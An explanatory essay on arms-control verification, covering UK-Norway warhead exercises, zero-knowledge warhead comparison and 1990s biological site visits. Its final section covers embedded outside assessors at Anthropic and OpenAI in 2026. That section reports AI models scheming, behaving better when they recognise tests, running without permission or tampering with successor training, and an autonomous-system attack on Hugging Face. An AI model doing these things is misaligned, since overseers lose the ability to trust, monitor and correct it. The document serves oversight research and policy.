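The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar collaboration in 2007, the first on this subject between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They invented a treaty between two fictional countries, Torland and Luvania, and practised inspecting each other. The exercises began in Norway, which played the nuclear power. The first visit, in December 2008, was to agree on the scope of the inspection, and the second, in June 2009, was to inspect the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead, according to the UK government's *UK arms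 control verification programme*.

The two countries swapped roles for the most revealing exercise, in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that it went badly. The British hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They did not give the Norwegians plans of the storage building and described it so ambiguously that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The Norwegians could not work out whether there were routes by which someone might remove material.

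They also could not judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the warhead container, because the British would not discuss how it was made. Rules on explosives and fire limited their time in the building and made it harder for them to talk to each other. They left with an incomplete picture of the site, even though the two countries were close allies and the warhead was imaginary.

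The two governments concluded that improvised visits are unlikely to be very useful for verification, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. They recommended agreeing on procedures and definitions well in advance. An AI company and its visitors could easily have a similar misunderstanding over a word like "deployment", which might or might not include use by the company's own staff.

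The two governments also warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for evidence.

The British and Norwegians also built an information barrier together, a light, battery-powered box that checked only whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in assembly code, which is closer to what the processor runs, to see which version was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tested the box on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, then modified it to make it more accurate. Norway and the United Kingdom still called it a research tool in 2015 and said several factors would make it challenging to use in a real inspection. There was also no treaty that required anyone to use it.

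### Comparing two warheads without recording either

Checking only a few agreed properties is a weak test because the host knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. The alternative is for the inspector to compare each object with a reference warhead that she already believes is real. She might pick one at random from the host's deployed missiles, for example, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. But a normal comparison would record the details of both warheads.

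A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Computer scientists invented such proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements, and some researchers now hope to use them for claims about AI models.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts again. If both buckets contain 4,349 marbles, the bags were almost certainly equal. But Bob doesn't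 know how many marbles were in the buckets at the start, so he can't tell whether each bag held 37 or 137.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) replaces the marbles with neutrons. A machine fires neutrons at the warhead, and detectors behind the warhead count how many get through at each point. These counts alone would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so before the inspection the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring a genuine warhead's total to the same number, *N*, at every detector. The host sets *N* to the count each detector would record with nothing in the way. A genuine warhead therefore produces a blank picture, which the inspector could have got by firing neutrons at empty detectors with no warhead in the way.

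Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented simulations with *N* = 5,000. Suppose that at one point the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead produce 1,800 counts, while those passing through a fake produce 2,300. The correct preload is 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200, but a cheating host might also prepare one of 5,000 − 2,300 = 2,700 to suit the fake.

| Object | Preload | Counts through the object | Total |
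|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3,200 (honest) | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Fake | 3,200 (honest) | 2,300 | 5,500 |
| Fake | 2,700 (dishonest) | 2,300 | 5,000 |
| Genuine | 2,700 (dishonest) | 1,800 | 4,500 |

Neutrons arrive at random, so a genuine warhead will rarely give exactly 5,000. The typical variation is the square root of the total, or about 71. A difference of 500 is about seven times this, far too large to be chance. A difference of 100 would be only 1.4 times the typical variation and could easily be chance. But if the two sides repeated the measurement 25 times and added up the results, the difference would grow to 2,500 while the typical variation grew only to about 354. The difference would then be about seven times the typical variation, enough to reveal the fake.

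The third row of the table shows why the host can't choose which preload goes with which object. He would use the dishonest preload for the fake and get a blank picture. Instead, he hands over the preloaded detectors without revealing their contents, and the inspector decides at random which set to use for the reference warhead and which for the object under inspection. If one set is honest and the other dishonest, there is a 50 percent chance that she will swap them, which would make both totals wrong. Over five rounds with new preloads, the chance of catching him rises to about 97 percent.

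Cheating gets harder as the number of warheads grows. If the host presents 25 warheads and one is a fake, he needs 26 sets of detectors, including one for the reference warhead. The inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of assigning the fake the set prepared to hide it, so she catches him 96 percent of the time. Getting caught would also reveal some of his secrets, because the mismatched image shows how the fake differs from the real design. An honest host must align his warheads carefully, because a badly aligned one could also leave a revealing image.

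### Testing the method on metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, with two-inch aluminium and steel cubes arranged under a metal hood in place of a warhead. The seven detectors were glass tubes of gel filled with tiny liquid droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes contained no electronics for either side to tamper with. The bubbles stayed in place, so the host could preload the tubes by exposing them to neutrons before the test.

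The random variation also has to be uninformative. If the host could put exactly 3,200 bubbles into a tube every time, only the 1,800 from the inspection would vary, and an inspector with many measurements could estimate the 1,800 from the spread of the totals. Preloading with real neutrons solves this because the 3,200 then vary in the same random way, so the total varies just as it would with no object there.

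The experimenters added up ten exposures for each arrangement, with an *N* of 1,191. The genuine arrangement gave a blank result within the expected noise. They also tested four fakes. Three, a mirror image and versions with one steel cube added or removed, were unmistakable. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and a genuine item would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tries. That might be enough to raise suspicion, but a government would want more measurements before accusing another of cheating. The experiment used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

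### Simpler electronics

Researchers are still trying to make information barriers that both sides can inspect. A modern chip may contain millions of components too small for X-rays to resolve, so nobody can rule out hidden functions. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier without digital chips, using about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, that are large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector.

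The device sends short pulses of neutrons through an object and counts how many arrive in two agreed periods of a few millionths of a second each. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in the first period but not in the second, so the ratio between the two counts shows how much uranium-235 is in their path. A sheet of uranium whose thickness only the host knows sits in front of the object and disguises its true ratio, much as Alice's buckets disguise the number of marbles in her bags.

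In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, gave 0.482, a gap of about six times the measurement error. This fake was easy to catch because the two materials are at opposite extremes of enrichment and both samples were flat plates. The researchers have not tested the device on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also leave open how to certify the parts and check the detector and cables that feed the circuit.

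Interest extends beyond the West. In 2025, the China Institute of Atomic Energy published its own zero-knowledge scheme, which also uses deep learning. But Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm, under an arms control agreement, that another state has dismantled nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and no agreement now exists under which anyone could use this equipment.

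## The failed exchange of visits to biological sites

While uranium monitors were working in Russia, the United States, Britain and Russia began visiting one another's biological sites. Unlike the monitors, these visitors had no number to check, and the visits left both sides at least as suspicious as before.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a weapons programme with 40 to 50 research and production facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Some belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, but under pressure he invited an American and British team to visit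 four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991.

David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, described them in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Long negotiations over the arrangements gave the Soviet hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk they kept the team out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing how germs spread through the air. At Koltsovo technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

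Gorbachev's invitation had been unconditional, but Soviet officials soon asked for return visits. In December 1991 they toured four American sites, including three military ones that had contributed to the weapons programme the United States ended in 1969. They found derelict weapons-filling lines at Pine Bluff in Arkansas and claimed that the Americans had mothballed their programme rather than ended it. (Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, dates the visit to one of these sites, Fort Detrick, to mid-1992, "just as the former USSR dissolved". The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, so Kelly's date is probably right.)

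### What the three governments agreed

The three governments announced a more formal arrangement on 14 September 1992. According to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Russia accepted visits to any non-military biological site "at any time". Visitors would have unrestricted access and could take samples, interview staff and make recordings, as long as they respected commercial secrets. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow.

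For military sites, the 1992 text only committed the governments to setting up a working group to discuss visits, although Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Russia had committed itself to opening its military biological facilities. Russia came closer to that commitment in May 1995, when it agreed in principle to visits to military sites that August. A year later the visits had not taken place, according to Leitenberg's earlier paper.

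The Americans and the Russians also wanted different things from the arrangement. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992), an article for the US government's information agency, presented it as a series of steps to bring Russia into compliance with the treaty. Russia wanted an exchange between equals, in which it could raise its own suspicions.

Under the rules Kelly describes, the visits would come in rounds of four sites. Visitors had to give 24 hours' notice, or a weekend's notice if travel was difficult, and hand over a statement of what they suspected. The host had to give a briefing and provide staff authorised to discuss past work.

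In May 1993 the three governments agreed to protect commercial secrets by restricting sampling and recording and by introducing managed access, which let hosts limit what visitors saw. These limits ended the "unrestricted access" of the previous September after eight months, before anyone had used it for an ordinary site visit.

### Four sites in Russia

In November 1992, the first event under the agreement was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. The American and British observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The Russians concluded that nothing improper was going on there, and the observers left frustrated.

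The site visits began in autumn 1993 with a veterinary institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk. In January 1994 the team went to another chemical plant, at Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. (Kelly dates the first pair to October, but a British minister told Parliament in April 1994 that they took place in September, according to Hansard (1994), the parliamentary record.)

The Russians and the visitors disagreed about the boundaries of three sites. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors suspected, but the Russians used the legal boundaries, which excluded those organisations. They also denied that Pokrov was connected to a nearby research institute. They offered to open adjoining facilities only if the visitors gave up other sites from their allowance of four.

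Kelly says that at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk the visitors still saw signs of weapons work done since 1975, when the treaty came into force. The sites had large production lines in hardened buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, room for weapons-filling lines, and stronger containment than their current work required.

The team reported these findings to Washington and London but not to the Russians, and the three governments made no joint assessment on the spot. After the visitors left, an honest manager at Berdsk would have had no written list of their doubts to answer.

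### Russian visitors at Pfizer

In February 1994 it was the Russians' turn to visit. They chose a government animal disease laboratory in New York state and two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer. At one of these, in Vigo, Indiana, the US government had prepared at the end of the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill weapons. The equipment was plainly from the 1940s and had survived because demolition would have cost too much. A week later the Russians visited Pfizer's site in Groton, Connecticut.

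Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians. Kelly says the company then gave them considerable access, and he records no refusals inside the plants. He thinks the visits probably did not harm its business. But a drug company has a lot to lose. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, notes that the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion.

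Pfizer also had almost nothing to gain, because even a perfect visit would only show that it was not making germ weapons, and its customers presumably did not suspect that it was. The American drug industry's trade association later objected to inspections in general. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes the association's 1998 warning of "risks to commercial reputations", lost secrets and extra costs.

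The chemical industry had been much more helpful. According to Tucker, American negotiators had consulted it on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1978 onwards, and it eventually supported the treaty. But the White House largely left the drug companies out when working on inspections for biological weapons.

Negotiators spent six years on those inspections, and the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Kelly counts the industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits as a contributing cause. The American ambassador gave the broader reason that the traditional approach to arms control "is not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The US Defense Department had also pressed for weaker inspections, partly to protect its own biodefence research. Pfizer's bad experience was probably a minor cause by comparison.

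The Russians' visit to a British company, Evans Medical in Liverpool, was calmer. They suspected it of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Kelly says the company showed it had never done anything the treaty prohibits. No visit could show that, and he would hardly have accepted the same claim from a Russian plant. He had good reason to be more suspicious of Russian claims, since defectors had described weapons work in Russia, but a Russian visitor might not have found that reason persuasive.

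### Equipment with two uses

A fermenter that grows anthrax for a weapon can also grow it for a vaccine. Tucker notes that similar equipment also makes products such as antibiotics, vitamins, beer and yogurt. A 50-litre fermenter could produce enough anthrax for a deadly arsenal within weeks, so a plant's small size is little evidence that its purpose is peaceful.

Taking samples does not solve the problem. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, a factory first produces a large quantity of the toxin and then, late in the process, disables it with formaldehyde. Inspectors who took a sample before that step would find active toxin whether the factory was making vaccine or weapons.

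Even a bomb test can have a defensive explanation. In Izvestiya's *Everything That They Say About Us Is a Myth* (1998), General Valentin Yevstigneyev said that Soviet specialists had built copies of small American bombs, filled them and set them off on an island in the Aral Sea to learn how to recognise an attack. Yevstigneyev had headed the military directorate that helped to run the Soviet weapons programme, so his account is weak evidence. But the Americans had a working test area at Dugway in Utah for studying how germs might spread, which Kelly accepts was defensive, and instruments at the two sites could have recorded similar clouds.

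The treaty depends on this difference in purpose. It allows germs for medicine and defence, and bans types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Russians later asked for precise definitions and permitted quantities, so that inspectors could judge objectively. Most other governments, including the American one, refused because a cheat could stay just within any listed limits. They had a point, but so did the Russians, because without an agreed standard the visitors could always ask for more and the hosts could always say they had shown enough. The same difficulty arises at AI sites.

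Inspectors can sometimes learn more from records than from equipment. In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors traced 17 tons of imported bacterial growth material that the Iraqis could not account for. Tucker calls this strong circumstantial evidence of large-scale weapons production. A fermenter can have an innocent purpose, but innocent use of that much growth material should leave products or records.

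A group of American drug industry specialists proposed something similar in CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004). Over five days, inspectors would compare documents, interviews and a sample of the final product, looking for activities that made no scientific or financial sense. The company could black out secrets that had nothing to do with the treaty. By contrast, the team that visited the Soviet institutes in 1991 had found documents impossible to work with. But the inspectors in Iraq had powers that the United Nations had imposed on a defeated country, and the specialists still needed companies to volunteer for trials.

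### How each side read a refusal

A host's refusal to open a room is evidence of guilt only if guilty hosts are more likely than innocent ones to refuse. For example, an inspector might think there is a 50 percent chance that a site is making weapons. If nine in ten guilty hosts would refuse to open a room, and six in ten innocent hosts would do the same to protect trade secrets, a refusal should raise her estimate only to 60 percent. If just one in ten innocent hosts would refuse, it should raise her estimate to 90 percent.

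Pfizer's resistance suggests that innocent hosts often want to refuse access. The Americans and British had better grounds for suspicion when their hosts' explanations contradicted each other or made no sense. At Obolensk, for example, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out. Such rules do exist, and Yevstigneyev told Izvestiya that anyone who entered his Ebola laboratory would need 21 days of quarantine. But the two sides had negotiated vaccination requirements before the 1991 visits, and Kelly considered the quarantine excuse spurious.

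The visitors could also compare what they heard with what defectors had told them, so it is hard to tell how much suspicion came from the visits themselves. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who took part in the 1991 visits on the Soviet side, later moved to the United States and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. Leitenberg says the doubts American and British officials still had in 1994 rested substantially on two new defectors, though the inspections had also found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose". The visits did not reassure the Americans. *MemCon* (1994), a note of a phone call that November from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, records that the United States "remains convinced" Russia had a weapons programme.

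Russian suspicions are harder to trace, and Kelly does not report what the visitors concluded about Pfizer. The Soviet side had publicly treated old American equipment as a sign that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. Yevstigneyev thought Washington wanted an inspection system on its own terms.

David Franz, an American army colonel and scientist who took part in the talks, later regretted that his side had tried to force the Russians to admit wrongdoing instead of working with them on a common problem, according to his remarks published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011). At a meeting in Moscow in October 1994, while the diplomats argued about how many laboratories each side could visit and what a host could cover up, he and a Russian colonel went into another room and settled the scientific wording in about twenty minutes. The experience later persuaded him to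 support a visit by Russian colleagues to his own institute. However, the colonels' task was easier than the diplomats' because they did not have to decide who could enter a Russian military laboratory.

### Why the process stopped

The governments made no more site visits after March 1994. In April the Americans and British gave the Russians a confidential account of their past weapons programmes, and the Russians gave nothing in return. In October the Russians described their programme, but left out much of what the Americans and British expected. A meeting in October 1995 only added to the list of disputes. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who did not reply.

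Kelly says the process finally collapsed from "a lack of collective resolve". Leitenberg blames Russia alone, writing that its negotiators caused the talks to fail while President Yeltsin lost interest. Kelly also blames Russia for refusing to open its military sites or fully account for its programme, so the two disagree mainly about why the process ended. The unanswered letter supports Kelly on that point. By then Washington had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed.

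### What the visitors learned

Kelly still calls the process "a significant achievement". The visits confirmed Pasechnik's descriptions of sites, which made his claims about other places more believable. They also produced evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty from 1975 to 1991, although the visitors found no "smoking gun". Several visitors later used the experience as inspectors in Iraq.

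Kelly's claims about the effects on Russia are weaker. He says the process encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But Yeltsin first did so in January, eight months before the three-way agreement, so only the earlier visits could have influenced him. Leitenberg gives most of the credit to Pasechnik's defection and the diplomatic pressure that followed. The Russians also dismantled some equipment at Obolensk and changed the work at Berdsk and Omutninsk, but Kelly admits he does not know how much of this the visits caused. Another possible cause is Russia's economic collapse, which had made weapons work hard to pay for.

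Kelly and Leitenberg also disagree about what foreigners learned later, when American and European aid programmes paid former weapons institutes to do civilian research. In 2002 Kelly thought that such programmes had built some confidence but rarely provided convincing evidence that Russia was obeying the treaty, and he worried that many of the old directors were still in charge. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that the aid had given foreigners access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and assurance that the work there was now legitimate. Leitenberg had 12 more years of evidence, and foreigners can learn more by working with an institute for years than by visiting it for two days.

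Even so, aid opened only the civilian part of the programme, Biopreparat, which Kelly considered peripheral. The military institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas (2016) reviewed the evidence in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. By then senior Russian officials had withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and were saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

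## Outside assessors inside American AI companies

The American and British visitors to Russia's biological sites spent little time at each one, and the Russians decided which rooms they saw. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, desks, company computers and much the same access to its internal systems as an employee has. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups, on tighter terms.

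In embedded assessment, independent assessors work inside an AI company with access to its staff and internal systems. None of these assessors represents a foreign government, so they are imperfect stand-ins for foreign inspectors. But they ask much the same questions a foreign inspector would, at companies with secrets to protect.

### The limits of testing a finished model

Until recently, outside groups often got access to a model only shortly before its release. They tested the final version, mostly over a remote connection, and learned little about what the company had done with the model in the months before.

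Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who build them, lists three problems with testing models only from outside the company in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a company's staff use a model long before the public does, so a misbehaving model could do serious damage before any outsider tested it. It might start running on the company's computers without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, safety also depends on how the company behaves, and testing the model will not show whether the company monitors every internal use of it or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Third, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

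Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo says the problem arose in development, long before the final version, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

The evidence that models recognise tests is fairly strong. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, put the rate of recognition at 1 to 2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). Hobbhahn also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it.

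Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 4 percent, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 90 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. An assessor inside the company can also look at records of the model's real work for staff, which looks less like a test.

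### What training records can add

Apollo Research worries mainly about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and researchers cannot follow its reasoning. Earlier versions may be worse at choosing when to misbehave, or their reasoning may be easier to follow. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, the copies that a developer saves during training. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect in checkpoints, but thinks it likely.

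Apollo describes three kinds of access. Assessors could test the checkpoints without learning how the developer made them. They could inspect the training data to see whether the developer had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Or they could review the developer's decisions during training. If the staff notice alarming reasoning, for instance, they might add examples of nicer reasoning and continue training. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it many times could train the model to produce harmless-looking reasoning. Assessors could not tell from the finished model how often this had happened, but they might be able to tell from a log of the staff's decisions.

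All this brings visitors close to the developer's secrets, which Apollo divides into two kinds. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so the host can keep it on its own computers and limit how much leaves. But an important detail of the training method can be short enough for a visitor to remember, and network controls can't protect against that. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Apollo points out that financial auditors and chip factories already handle secrets of this kind for competing clients.

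A confidentiality agreement gives an American company less protection against a foreign visitor. The company can sue an American auditor who breaks the agreement, but it may have no practical remedy against a foreign official who has gone home.

Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its argument about incentives is still good. Developers already study their training runs, but mainly to find faults that would annoy customers, and a model that hides its aims well may not show any such faults.

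### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included embedded assessors in a proposal to slow AI development. Every leading company would give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors governments sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would go first whatever its rivals did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

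The same month, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a much looser promise than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can work with an auditor who never enters the building.

The difference mattered when OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this is plausibly true. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, which the agreements do not meet. He was still glad that OpenAI had invited credible assessors without being forced to.

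### METR at Anthropic

The six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools on computers that the company supplies. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions of some sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

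Anthropic expects its evaluators to examine information it will not publish and to report what that information implies. It says evaluators should understand how tests go wrong and should neither own shares in the company they assess nor depend on it.

METR criticised Anthropic's work before it began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automating AI research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, for reasons including the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

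In November METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version of the same document, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

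METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but readers could as easily have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3. Only someone who had seen the private document could have pointed this out, which shows what an assessor with access can add.

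The same reports show the arrangement's limits. Anthropic has described the redactions it can require as narrow, but in this case it could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of METR's best evidence. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

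This matters more because METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the missing evidence. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question that experts with all the evidence found difficult, whereas with something as simple as a uranium measurement, they would only have had to trust that METR had copied the number correctly.

### Should assessors publish verdicts or evidence?

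Before the November reports, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that readers should not have to do this. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. She thinks that most of the claims AI companies make about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify, and that outsiders can help most by producing better evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could join the debate about safety standards. Publication would also expose bad assessors, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell whether the investigation was careful or friendly.

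Her example was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August. She thought that anyone who read the report carefully could interpret it about as well as she could, which was not true of the November assessment. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since investigators can describe an attack without explaining how to build a better model.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make definite safety claims and that assessors try to prove them true or false. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests four claims: that training did not reward the model for working against its developers, that strong tests do not lead the model to do so, that the model has never tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

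These claims are specific enough to be disproved, which answers part of Cotra's objection. A single recorded attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. But finding no attempts would support it only to the extent that monitors had covered the model's work, and a clever attempt might leave no obvious trace. So to confirm the claim, an assessor would have to do much of the open-ended investigation that Cotra recommends.

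### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

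Apollo's team will examine the four claims. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, and can test checkpoints and read the monitors' records. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will examine the monitors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge whether OpenAI's tests are good enough to catch deception and manipulation.

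Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, analyse what happens inside a model as it works. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer without telling the public much about OpenAI's practices.

The terms vary considerably, even between assessors at the same company:

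| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, as Amodei pledged | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like use of internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

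Transluce's staff will see at least one internal-only model, but under the last restriction the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released. This is awkward because a main argument for putting assessors inside companies was that serious risks can arise before release. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

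### Seven questions about the terms

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* in September, before either company had announced its terms. The paper considers seven questions that a company and its assessors have to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation.

GovAI recommends that assessments start with at least three subjects: how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so its choice of subjects is reasonable. The bigger uncertainty is how much of each subject the assessors will see.

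Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and so partly controls what evidence Transluce sees. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. In the Nuclear Cities Initiative, by contrast, the two governments argued about 25 refused visits but never produced the total number of requests.

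The assessors also have to talk to people, but Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

An engineer might tell Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo found the gap in the monitoring records, it could report it. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for a written statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. This is better than the director's certificates that American officials were willing to accept from Russian nuclear sites, because the assessor chooses the question and can publicise a refusal. But the engineer would have to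 trust that OpenAI would not work out who had talked.

Duration and timing affect how easily a company could prepare for the assessors. GovAI wants continuous assessment, since a company could be unusually careful for six weeks and then stop. Tests just before a release can also delay it. Apollo argues that work on training records can run alongside the training without causing delays.

Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides the equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company with secrets needs some screening, but it could also use that screening to keep out a difficult assessor, much as Russia could refuse a permit.

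GovAI recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo plans two reports from its pilot, one about training and another about testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. It may also ask for a delay, which is sensible when publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker. But the agreement needs a deadline so that OpenAI can't use delays to block publication.

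When the two sides disagree, Transluce must escalate first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's structure, and the agreement gives Transluce no outside body to appeal to. The Nuclear Cities Initiative had a joint committee with members from both governments, though it did not work very well either.

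### Less access than OpenAI promised?

Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge as soon as OpenAI announced them. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said that employees help assessors find their blind spots. None of the groups could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

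The criticism is fair, and Transluce, one of the assessors, agreed with it. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, though the two organizations intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

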